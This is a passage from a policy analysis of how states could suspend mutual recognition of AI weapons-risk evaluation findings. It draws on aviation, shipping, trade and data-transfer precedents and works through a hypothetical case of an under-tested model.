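The following proposed draft combines the more useful parts of these agreements with some rules specific to AI. It does not reproduce any existing treaty.

1. A finding covers only the certified version. It expires six months after the test, or earlier for any version in which the developer has changed the weights or tools or weakened the safeguards.
2. A state may suspend a finding if the certified version scores above the agreed threshold in a documented test and a second team gets the same result. It may also do so if the certifying state fails to provide access to the archived version and the test records within 10 days of a request.
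3. A state may suspend every finding that used a particular method if the records show that a fault in the method could have lowered the scores of other models. It may suspend a laboratory if faults affect several of its methods, or if the laboratory has hidden or altered records.
4. The suspending state sends a written notice that gives its reasons, the test conditions, the scores and a list of the findings affected. The suspension of one finding takes effect when the notice arrives. The suspension of a method takes effect after 10 days, and that of a laboratory after 20. The certifying state and the laboratory may use that time to reply.
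5. Earlier findings outside the notice remain valid. For each one inside it, the suspending state's regulator decides within 30 days whether people may go on using the model, and on what conditions. It considers the present danger, whether or not anyone was at fault. A laboratory that both states trust may take over the finding and retest the model.
6. A suspension lapses after 90 days. The suspending state may renew it once, for another 90 days, if it has new evidence. After that it may continue the suspension only if a joint test confirms the danger or the certifying state refuses to take part in one.
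7. If a state reports its own laboratory's error before its partner has raised the matter, the suspension covers only the findings that the error affected.

The second rule requires more evidence than an emergency restriction, which one documented test can justify. State B can impose the restriction first and use its 30 days to have a second team repeat the test. A score of 55 for the certified version would then be enough to suspend the finding, despite its wide margin of error. That is a low standard of proof, but the suspension is temporary and affects one model. The third rule affects many more models, so it requires evidence of an actual fault.

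The expiry date in the first rule is short by the standards of other fields. Springlex's *Article 44 Certificates* gives the AI Act's limit as five years for some AI systems. Issuers of IT-security certificates used to set no limit. SOG-IS, a group of European states that recognise one another's IT-security certificates, explains in *Certificate validity* that without one, buyers could not judge whether a product was still suitable, because attackers' know-how changes. Evaluators' know-how changes too. With a six-month limit, State A would have had to retest the model three months before State B discovered the problem.

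### Objections to the clause

State A could object that the clause lets State B suspend a finding before anyone in State A can answer. The 1998 agreement lets an accused laboratory answer first. But State B will normally have restricted the model already, so a 10-day wait would protect State A's reputation more than its trade. The case for hearing the laboratory first is much stronger when its whole business is at risk, and the draft gives it 20 days to answer in that situation.

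Because a suspension ends automatically after 180 days, recognition returns with the danger unresolved if the joint test is late for a reason other than refusal, such as a broken tool or a disagreement over the tasks. The states could let the suspension continue until the test is complete, but then State B would have a reason to delay it. As a compromise, a third state's laboratory could run the test if the parties have not finished it by day 150. Neither the 180-day limit nor this compromise leaves time for a large trial with people, so the joint test would have to rely on proxy tasks.

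If findings expired after six months, a laboratory with 40 in force would also have to run 80 tests a year, in a field already short of specialists. The states could make the period depend on the score, so that a finding lasted 18 months for a model that scored 10 and three months for one that scored 45. Under that scheme, the finding on Model M, which scored 31, might have lasted nine months or more, and State A would have retested the model no earlier than State B's discovery. Longer periods reduce the number of tests, but some models will cross the threshold unnoticed.

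A suspension can also help attackers. If State B announces that it has suspended 12 biological findings because of one fault, it gives anyone looking for a dangerous model a list of 12 to try. The notice to State A should therefore stay confidential until State B has restricted the models most likely to exceed the threshold. The suspension can't be kept completely secret, because developers have to know that their certificates are in doubt and customers will notice when a model disappears.

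The seventh rule is meant to encourage honesty, because a government that expects to lose recognition of its whole laboratory over a small mistake has a reason to hide it. But State A could abuse the rule by confessing to a minor fault when it suspects State B is about to find a major one. The cap on the suspension should therefore apply only to the error State A reported, and State B should remain free to act on anything else it finds in the logs.

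A state that recognises foreign findings because it has no laboratory would also find the clause hard to use, since it cannot run one test, let alone have a second team repeat it. The 1998 and Swiss agreements do not oblige either party to accept results from third countries, but an AI agreement could let a state cite another government's test as evidence for a suspension. If State B published its result for Model M, a smaller State C could then also suspend recognition of State A's finding. State C would still depend on foreign evaluators, and if State B's test was wrong, both states would have suspended recognition of a sound finding.

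## Who decides the dispute, and by what standard

State A may contest the suspension by disputing State B's score, or it may accept the score and argue that State B broke the agreement or blamed a laboratory for not knowing what evaluators learned later. No public agreement names anyone to decide such a dispute over a weapons-risk finding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that governments often leave national-security rules on AI unpublished, so a confidential agreement could exist. The rules below are existing law or practice in other fields, and applying them to Model M is an inference.

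### Seven possible deciders

The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are judgements based on how similar bodies work. An arbitral panel is a small group that the two states appoint to judge one case.

| Decider | Expertise in AI testing | Independence | Speed | Access to secret evidence | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Moderate | None, since both parties sit on it | Days, or never | Good between allies | Only when both states agree |
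| Joint expert team | High | Half from each side | Weeks | Good, with clearances | None, unless the agreement makes its facts final |
| Third state's laboratory | High | Depends on its ties to each side | Weeks | Needs consent from State A and the developer | Only if both states accept its result in advance |
| Arbitral panel | Low without its own experts | High | Months | Possible under special rules | Binding in international law |
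| WTO panel | Low | High | A year or more | Poor, since a state may withhold it | A losing state can block the ruling |
| Domestic court | Low | High in some countries | Months to years | Closed hearings in some countries | Binds its own government only |
| New international body | Could be high | Depends on its board | Unknown | Poor between rivals | Depends on its treaty |

None of the bodies that could decide the dispute combines deep knowledge of AI testing with much power to bind a government. An agreement can address this by giving a laboratory the final decision on scores and a legal body the final decision on the treaty.

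### What deadlock does in a joint committee

A committee that acts by consensus cannot act unless both sides agree, so the side that benefits from inaction wins. If the committee deadlocks under the 1998 transatlantic agreement, State B can suspend a laboratory but cannot remove it permanently. Under the Swiss agreement, the laboratory stays suspended. The rule on what happens after a deadlock therefore matters more than the committee's membership or voting procedure.

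The invented figures used earlier for emergency restrictions suggest that the rule should depend on when the deadlock occurs. A week's restriction did 1 unit of harm, and a week's use of a dangerous model did 20. If there is a 30% chance that Model M is dangerous, ten weeks of deadlock would cause an average of 60 units of harm with the model on sale and 10 with it restricted, so an early deadlock should leave the restriction in place. Some months later, a week's restriction might do 5 units of harm and a week's use of a dangerous model 10. At the same 30% chance, leaving the model on sale would cause an average of 3 units of harm a week and restricting it would cause 5, so a late deadlock should end the restriction.

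Because the rule favors State B at first and State A later, it also gives both states a reason to settle. State A wants a quick agreement because it loses out every week the suspension lasts, and State B wants one before the suspension lapses. State A could still wait out the 90 days, so the 90-day period should pause whenever State A withholds the archived model or the test records.

### Why security agencies keep disputes out of court

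Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement refer a disagreement over an IT-security certificate to a management committee if negotiation fails. They also promise not to try to enforce the arrangement in any court or tribunal.

Governments have good reasons to avoid binding court judgments on security matters. To defend its refusal of a certificate in court, a government might have to reveal a flaw that only its own experts know about. State B would have to show judges, and probably the developer's lawyers, the prompts that get dangerous help from Model M. A binding judgment could also require a government to rely on a product it believes is unsafe. Intelligence services often help run these schemes (the National Security Agency manages the American one), and they would probably not have joined if foreign judges could overrule them.

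If State B refuses Model M's certificate to protect its own developers, State A can complain to the committee but can't get an order or compensation. Members mostly behave well because they expect to need one another's recognition again. That restraint is weaker when State A builds and tests the models and State B only imports them, because State A then has no certificates from State B to refuse in return.

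### Joint teams and third-state laboratories

In a joint expert team, evaluators from both states examine the archived model and the logs together in one room, much as aviation regulators jointly reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX. The team can see secret evidence because each member has a clearance and the host government has agreed to admit them all. A team with three members from each side may split evenly over whether anyone was at fault for a low score, but it is less likely to split over the score itself. It should therefore carry out the five-run test, report the scores and record any disagreement about what they mean.

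A third state's laboratory avoids an even split, but it may not be able to access the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that national AI institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. This is a reason for institutes to recognise each other's results, but it also stops a neutral laboratory from checking them. The neutral evaluators would probably have to work on the developer's premises, under State A's security rules. There are also few to choose from. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has members from nine countries and the European Union. If State A and State B both belong, seven countries and the Union remain, and some of those will depend on one side's models or market.

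One neutral test may not be enough to reopen the market. In the earlier example, a model that State B's test flagged had about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the neutral test is equally accurate, catching 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones. If it also flags Model M, the chance of danger rises to about 77%. If it clears Model M, the chance falls to about 9%, still above the 5% threshold for a restriction. A second clean result would lower it to about 2%.

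These figures depend on the laboratories making independent mistakes. If the neutral laboratory used State A's protocol and the same 100 tasks, it could repeat State A's error, and a clean result would prove much less. The neutral laboratory should write new tasks and choose its own methods.

### Arbitration, and who sorts the questions

In arbitration, each state usually appoints one member, and those two choose a chair, which gives the panel an odd number and prevents a tie. A state can keep the case from starting by refusing to appoint anyone, so the agreement should name an outsider, such as the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, to appoint the missing member. Arbitrators can meet in private, restrict secret documents to people with security clearance, and award compensation. No police force can make a government pay, but the agreement could let the winner suspend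 obligations of equal value.

The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, separates technical questions from legal ones. A neutral expert, who must be an engineer, decides listed technical questions about dams and rivers, and a court of arbitration decides other disputes. In 2007 a neutral expert settled an argument over India's Baglihar dam, about two years after Pakistan had asked for one.

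In 2016 India and Pakistan disagreed about which procedure to use for two other projects, with India asking for an expert and Pakistan for a court. In 2022 the World Bank, which helps run the procedure, appointed both. To prevent this, an AI agreement should list in advance the questions that go to the laboratory: which version it tested, under what settings, and with what score. The chair of the arbitral panel could decide who should answer any unlisted question.

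### The World Trade Organization

State A could complain to the World Trade Organization that the restriction is an unjustified barrier to trade, if WTO rules cover the model. A panel of three people, usually trade officials or lawyers, would hear the case. Panels are supposed to finish within six to nine months, but they often take longer. A victory would not normally compensate developers for past losses, because WTO remedies apply to the future.

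In 2008, at a later stage of the dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a panel should check whether a government's risk assessment has a respectable scientific basis, whether its reasoning is coherent, and whether its results support the measure. The panel should not decide whether the assessment is correct. The scientific basis can be a minority view among scientists. The Appellate Body also criticised the panel for consulting two experts who had worked on the international assessments that the European side was disputing. AI evaluation has so few specialists that a panel on Model M would struggle to avoid the same conflict of interest.

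The 2008 ruling concerns food, animal and plant health. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which is more likely to apply to Model M, contains less about science and lists available scientific and technical information as only one of the things to consider. If a panel followed the 2008 ruling's approach, it would probably accept a documented test that a second team had repeated. The panel would be judging State B's restriction, so it might never decide whether State A's laboratory made a mistake.

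State B could also rely on the security exception. The WTO agreements on goods and services let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that panels cannot review such a claim, but in 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that they can. Under that ruling, the panel decides whether an emergency exists, and the government then has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as it acts in good faith and its explanation is plausible. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency.

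A dangerous chatbot sold between friendly states might not count as an emergency in international relations. But members may withhold information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests, so the panel might have to rule without seeing Model M's answers.

The ruling might also never take effect. A state that loses before a panel can leave the case unfinished by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reported the hundredth refusal in September 2026. The WTO's General Council met the next month but made no decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

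This deadlock favours State B, which could lose the case, appeal and keep its restriction. Some members, including the European Union, China and Japan, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, so State A would be in a stronger position if both states had joined that agreement.

### When a court ends recognition

A court can end recognition even when both governments want to keep it. Under EU law, companies may send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission decides that the country protects the data adequately. In 2016 the Commission made such a decision for American companies that joined the Privacy Shield scheme. A complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook's transfers reached the Irish High Court, which referred questions to the EU's highest court.

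On 16 July 2020 the judges struck down the decision, which the Commission had defended, but upheld the standard contract clauses that companies could use instead (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). They required foreign protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's (Wahl, *EU-US Data Transfers*, 2020). The American system failed because of US surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies, according to a statement from noyb, Schrems's campaign group (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). The judges allowed no transition period (Court of Justice of the European Union, summary).

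The US Commerce Department kept running Privacy Shield and told participants that their obligations still applied, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. American companies were therefore still bound by the scheme but could no longer use it to receive European data. The Commission did not adopt a replacement until 10 July 2023, almost three years later.

The replacement still stands. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's dismissal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the scheme. noyb, which counts 259 places where the EU's decision relies on the agency's independence, has called for an orderly withdrawal.

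The EU's data-protection board asked the Commission to review the scheme in July, and Schrems is drafting another challenge. Even so, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials on both sides were confident in November, when the scheme had more than 3,700 participants and the appeal was still undecided.

State B could face similar litigation. A resident might ask a court to cancel its recognition of State A's finding, or the developer might ask a court to cancel the suspension. State B would have to obey either ruling, even if its joint committee had agreed otherwise. The agreement should therefore provide a fallback, as the contract clauses did for data. The obvious one is to let the developer submit Model M directly to State B's laboratory.

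Judges would find Model M harder to assess than data transfers, where they mainly had to compare legal systems. On complex technical matters, EU courts usually check only for manifest error and leave the rest to the regulator. Secret evidence makes the task harder. Britain, for example, allows closed hearings in which a security-cleared advocate represents the excluded party but generally can't discuss the secret evidence with them. A court in State B is unlikely to rule on whether State A is at fault, because states are normally immune from foreign courts for official acts such as certifying a product.

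### Judging a test by the methods of its time

State B should use today's methods to decide whether it can still rely on the finding, because an attacker can use them too. But whoever judges whether State A's laboratory did its work properly should use the methods available on the day of the test, because a careful laboratory should not be faulted for missing what only later methods could find.

SOG-IS, the European IT-security group, similarly distinguishes between technical and administrative validity. It considers a certificate technically valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. Administrative validity, which lasts five years by default, determines how long the product stays on the official list. Unless a reassessment against the latest attacks extends that period, the product then moves to an archive and its certificate no longer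 counts as valid. Throughout the administrative validity period, users have to decide for themselves whether the product still suits their needs.

By the same reasoning, State A would not be responsible for techniques that appeared after its test, and State B could stop relying on the finding without accusing anyone. Leaving users to watch for new attacks is less suitable for weapons risk, because a bank can reconsider its choice of firewall, but the victims of a weapon never chose Model M or saw its certificate. State A holds the records and knows how it tested the model, so the agreement should require it to reassess the finding when better methods appear.

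Courts applying European product-liability law also have to decide what someone should have known at the time. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time it supplied the product could not have revealed the defect. In 1997 the Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. By analogy, State A's laboratory would have no excuse for missing a published technique, even if its staff had never heard of it.

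### Model M under both standards

In the five-run test, the certified version of Model M scored 31 with State A's original method, 47 with the best methods available at certification and 55 with State B's newer method. The threshold is 50, so the finding that the model fell below it was correct by the standard of the time but is no longer reliable by today's.

State A's laboratory still missed 16 points. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether someone was careless and, separately, whether the carelessness caused the harm. If a competent laboratory would have used the better methods, State A's laboratory was careless, but its carelessness did not change the finding. It should not have to pay for the harm that followed from certifying Model M, but it should have to correct its protocol and re-examine its other findings, since the same shortfall would have caused a real score of 56 to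 be reported as 40.

Sampling error complicates this conclusion. The score of 47 comes from 100 tasks and has a standard error of about 5 points. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 27% chance that the true rate was above 50. A decider who goes by the balance of probabilities would clear State A, while one who divides responsibility according to probability would assign it 27% of the loss. Defining the threshold in the agreement as a number of tasks solved in the agreed test would avoid this argument, because 47 is below 50 whatever the true rate.

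State A could also become at fault after certification. Suppose public methods improved steadily over the nine months and raised the certified version's score from 47 to 55, about 0.9 points a month. The score would have passed 50 after a little over three months. If State A had a duty to reassess the finding, it would be at fault for doing nothing in the remaining five or six months.

The original score would also have misled State A about how long it could wait before looking again. At a rise of 0.9 points a month, a model that scores 31 takes about 21 months to reach 50, while one that scores 47 takes just over three months. Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is and the finding seem likely to hold for much longer.

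State B might prefer strict liability, under which State A would answer for any finding that later proved wrong, however careful its laboratory had been. This would avoid arguments about what the laboratory could have known and give State A a strong reason to test thoroughly. But Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. A government that had to guarantee safety would probably stop issuing findings to foreign partners. Strict liability better suits duties that State A fully controls, such as keeping the logs.

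### Who has to prove what

When a score is close to the threshold, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. The score of 55 has a 95% interval of about 45 to 65, so State B cannot show at that level of confidence that the certified version exceeds 50, and State A cannot show that it does not. Whichever state bears the burden of proof at that standard loses. On the balance of probabilities, State B wins, because the chance that the true rate is above 50 is about 84%.

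Scholefield and colleagues review conflicting views on who should carry the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, and he wants tests that would convince anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If State B had to wait for the kind of proof Righetti wants, Model M could stay on sale for a year or more.

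The burden of proof could instead depend on what each side is asking for. State A and the developer would have to prove that Model M is safe enough to return, because wrongly readmitting it could do far more harm than a delay. State B would have to prove that State A's laboratory was at fault, because it is making the accusation. Whoever decides the dispute could then keep the model restricted and clear the laboratory on the same evidence.

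### Proposals for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or AI projects. It would check whether State A's rules met minimum international standards and whether State A enforced them. Other states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them.

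A state might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others enforce international rules, but under this arrangement they would have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans.

The organisation would be poorly suited to judging most disputes like the one over Model M. A jurisdiction with a sound regulator would keep its certificate even if one laboratory had tested one model badly, and State B would still need someone to confirm the score of 55. Taking away State A's certificate would punish every AI company in the country. The organisation would be more useful if State A's regulator had concealed a faulty test, because a neutral verdict on the regulator's oversight would carry more weight than an accusation from a trading partner.

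Trager and colleagues would leave contact with companies to domestic regulators, partly because states might use international monitoring to obtain leading developers' technology. State A would find this arrangement easier to accept, but its own regulator would then control the evidence in any case brought against State A.

In September 2026, the President of Finland published a call asking UN members to consider a new institution that would write standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together once a model passes a capability threshold. "Enable verification" could mean only supplying methods or arranging access to models, and the call does not mention binding rulings. The institution could still help by convening states. If the agreed threshold counted as a trigger, Model M's score would trigger a meeting between State A and State B even if their joint committee had stopped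 talking. But the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the original signatories, so support from some of the countries with the most advanced developers or testing bodies is uncertain.

Others want a body with more power or wider membership. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems needs legitimacy beyond a single group of democracies. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, builds on a Chinese initiative of July 2025 and proposes a treaty organisation to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Wide membership would make a ruling harder to dismiss as one bloc's opinion. But it would also make State B less willing to hand over Model M's most dangerous answers. Without those answers, the body could judge little more than whether the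 parties had followed the procedure.

Existing AI institutes could also take on the role. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of these institutes could have development paused when a model's risk is unacceptable. Member states would enforce the pause. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes an international agency growing out of the same kind of network, first through evaluations and later through monitoring and inspections. He warns that building such institutions may take years or decades.

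The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has much of the expertise a technical referee needs, but its published guidance gives it no authority to settle disputes. The guidance also leaves out human uplift studies and attempts to break safeguards, so the Network has no agreed method for answering some of the questions about Model M. The Network's members may include both parties' laboratories, and its members wrote the common methods that State A's laboratory may have followed. A developer could object to them as referees for the same reason the European side objected to the experts in the beef case.

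The Network could take on a smaller role without a new treaty. It could keep a list of laboratories willing to act as referees and, when two states ask, choose one by lot from those with no stake in the result. The chosen laboratory would test the archived version of the model on fresh tasks and report only the scores. State A and State B would have to promise in their own agreement to give the laboratory access to the model and accept its scores, before either knew which side the result would favour.

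## What it costs to declare a partner's assessment deficient

A state that announces that its partner's assessment was deficient can face serious consequences, even if it is right about the model and has fully followed the agreement. No government is known to have made such an announcement about a weapons-risk finding. The evidence on the consequences comes from aviation and shipping, and applying it to State A and State B is an inference. In the best-documented case, Europe stopped relying on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX.

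### How Europe came to ground an American aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month. Under a 2011 agreement, each agency was to rely on the other's tests "to the maximum extent practicable", according to Claims Journal, an insurance news site. EASA therefore concentrated on the changes it knew were new, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. It did not look closely at MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor failed. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as novel or critical. State B could miss a danger in Model M in the same way if it read only what State A chose to emphasise.

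A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed with 157 people on board. Two days later, without waiting for the FAA this time, EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those of foreign airlines, because technical evidence suggested that the two accidents had similar causes. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

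### The multinational review

The FAA commissioned an outside review of how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The team had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the European Union. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident-investigation board, chaired the team, and none of the FAA's representatives had worked on certifying the MAX. The members met in person for four weeks in all and read the certification records that Boeing held.

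The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The FAA had delegated a high share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the review team heard of undue pressure on some of them. The review also found that Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments as MCAS changed during development. Because MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, the officials who assessed pilot training were not fully aware of it.

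The team also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on modified aircraft, but that the rule was inadequate because it did not properly address the cumulative effect of many changes. State A's laboratory may likewise have correctly followed an inadequate protocol.

Hart (2019), in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, told senators that the international review of the FAA's certification process was not meant to determine fault or blame. Members could make recommendations without seeking consensus, and Boeing and the FAA could check the facts before publication. Hart said no aviation regulator had previously volunteered for such a review and then published the result.

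### Four conditions and 20 months of work

EASA had begun its own inquiry by then. On 1 April 2019 it told the FAA what it intended to examine, and in September its director, Patrick Ky, discussed four conditions for the MAX's return with the European Parliament. Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* lists them. EASA would approve every design change without delegating anything to the FAA, and would complete a broader independent review of the design. Investigators would have to understand both accidents sufficiently, and airlines would have to train their crews adequately. The broader review covered systems that the agreement had left to the FAA. Ky admitted that it was "not very popular with our American colleagues", according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

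EASA (2020) reported that the work took around 20 experts about 20 months. If they all worked on it full time, that is about 33 years of expert labour on one family of aircraft. They ran their own test flights and simulator sessions, and audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight computer. They found that a fault in one bundle of wires could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. In some simulator tests, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods went beyond MCAS.

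In the end EASA required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA. The two agencies differed only on operational details, such as whether pilots could switch off a false stall warning and whether they could use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. The European review was still useful. EASA credits its wider inquiry with leading to the wiring change, and it could vouch for the aircraft to European passengers based on its own tests.

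### Whether Europe formally suspended recognition

No public record indicates that Europe used the agreement's suspension clause. EASA grounded the MAX with its own safety directives, and its account of the case mentions no suspension of American findings. EASA could not have ordered one, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 7 March 2011 concerning the conclusion of the Agreement* (2011) gives that power to the European Commission, which must first consult a special committee.

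The clause was still hypothetical in March 2024, two months after a panel tore off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Plucinska and Hepher (2024) asked EASA's acting director, Luc Tytgat, whether he would stop recognising American approvals of Boeing's production. He answered, "If need be, yes", but said that no such step was imminent. They called such steps rare, so there may have been an earlier suspension in some smaller matter.

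A formal suspension would also have done little against the MAX, because it would have left the 2017 approval in force. Europe instead informally stopped relying on the FAA for one family of aircraft and kept the agreement running for everything else. The two agencies continued to update their joint procedures, most recently with effect from June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

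### Closer scrutiny and repaired relations

The effects outlasted the grounding. When EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, Ky said his agency had been steadily reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects and would now reverse that trend. The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets* reported that Canadian and Brazilian designs would also get closer scrutiny, even though the MAX was American. Broderick's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* describes a widening gap between the two agencies and quotes a written complaint to the regulators that differing interpretations of a shared rule on cockpit alerts had forced late design changes without making aircraft safer.

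Relations between the FAA and EASA recovered slowly. In 2024 the FAA for the first time invited EASA to observe one of its audits of Boeing, after American inspectors had attended a European audit of an Airbus plant. In June 2026 officials from both agencies described relations as much better and said they were preparing a data-sharing agreement (Shepardson, *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes*). That month the agencies also agreed to cooperate more on approvals, with regular reviews by their leaders (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

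Better relations have not restored EASA's old reliance on the FAA. At the June conference, the FAA's deputy head expected EASA to approve the last two MAX versions at the same time as the FAA or very soon after. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August and the MAX 10 on 20 October (Lapers, *updt • La FAA certifie le Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Boeing was then still hoping for European approval of the MAX 10 within "months" (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”*). Boeing plans the first deliveries for 2027 (Blick, *Le Boeing 737 MAX 10 obtient enfin sa certification*, 2026).

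The MAX now includes some of the changes EASA demanded. The MAX 10 has an improved version of the sensor system behind the crashes, as Boeing promised EASA in 2021, and the improved system will become standard on every MAX. The FAA also required an updated crew-alerting system on the MAX 7, according to Aerospace Testing International. EASA had criticised the old one, but American legislation and accident investigators had also called for changes.

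### Mexico's downgrade

The United States used a blunter method with Mexico. The FAA publishes ratings of foreign aviation regulators, giving Category 1 to those that meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and Category 2 to those that do not. A Category 2 rating is a public declaration that another government's oversight is deficient, though the programme is not mutual recognition, because the United States makes the judgement alone.

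The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021, after an assessment that ran from October 2020 to February 2021. It had faulted Mexico's aviation regulator, but much of the cost fell on airlines. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones, even from the government's new airport near Mexico City. Their American competitors could expand as travel recovered from the pandemic. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers, which disrupted the partnership between Delta and Aeroméxico.

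Mexico regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after losing it, having changed its aviation laws and received technical help from the FAA. The pressure seems to have worked, though perhaps not permanently. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating that December, but Mexico's regulator fell short again 11 years after that first downgrade.

### The Philippine seafarers

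The European Union was far more patient with the Philippines. EU countries may accept ships' officers trained abroad if the European Commission recognises the foreign country's training and certification system. European inspectors found shortcomings in the Philippine system in 2006 and in several later inspections. In December 2021 the Commission warned that it might withdraw recognition, and the Philippines replied in March 2022 with a description of its reforms. On 31 March 2023 the Commission announced that it would keep recognising Philippine certificates, citing serious efforts to comply, and offered more technical help.

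About 50,000 Filipino masters and officers were working on EU-flagged ships at the time. EU rules let officers keep the endorsements they already hold, so withdrawing recognition would mainly have shut out newcomers and blocked some promotions. The warning was still credible, because the EU had withdrawn recognition from Georgia in 2010 and not restored it until 2013.

The Philippines kept its recognition and improved its system, so the EU avoided most of the costs that followed the Mexican downgrade. But officers certified under a system with known shortcomings served on European ships for about 17 years, and the most visible reforms came after the explicit warning. AI models are released too quickly for State B to give State A even two years to improve.

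### Separating the costs

Retaliation is the most obvious risk. In 2021 analysts warned that the FAA might respond to European scrutiny by increasing its oversight of Airbus, but none of the later reporting cited here mentions such a response. The United States and Europe both build aircraft and need each other's approval, so each had a reason for restraint. State B only imports models, so it lacks this leverage over State A. State A might retaliate in another field, through tariffs or limits on chip exports, where the connection would be hard to prove.

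The commercial harm is easy to overstate. The MAX was out of service in Europe for more than 22 months, but American airlines could not fly it for most of that time either. The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020, and EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021. Europe's separate decision therefore added about ten weeks, plus whatever delay its demands caused earlier. For Model M, State B should likewise count only the losses its announcement adds to those from the emergency restriction.

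Damage to the partner's standing with other states can spread much further. Ky predicted in 2019 that other authorities would want a second opinion after the FAA cleared the MAX, and remarked that "it was not like this a year ago". Suppose ten states recognise State A's 40 findings. If all ten lose confidence and retest every model, the world's few evaluators have to run 400 new tests. Some loss of standing is deserved, and other states need to know about a real fault, but the loss is wasteful when it extends to work that the fault did not affect.

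A harsh announcement can also discourage the next honest report. Suppose State A's laboratory discovers that a wrong setting affected 12 of its 40 findings, and each suspended finding does it equal harm. State B suspends those 12 if the laboratory reports the mistake, but all 40 if the laboratory stays silent and State B finds out. Reporting then does the laboratory less expected harm whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 12/40, or 30%.

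Suppose State B also issues a public declaration of deficiency, and State A loses another 20 units as a result, whether or not it came forward. The break-even chance rises to 32/60, or 53%, which makes silence more attractive. If State B instead reserves the declaration for errors that State A concealed, the break-even chance falls to 12/60, or 20%. State B can also rely less on State A's candour by opening a channel for whistleblowers. Several whistleblowers wrote directly to EASA before it cleared the MAX.

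### When the developer's government controls access

State B could also lose the models and information it needs for its own tests. On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and had then reversed the request. The account rests on the Telegraph's reporting alone, since the Straits Times carried only Reuters' summary of the story and neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately commented.

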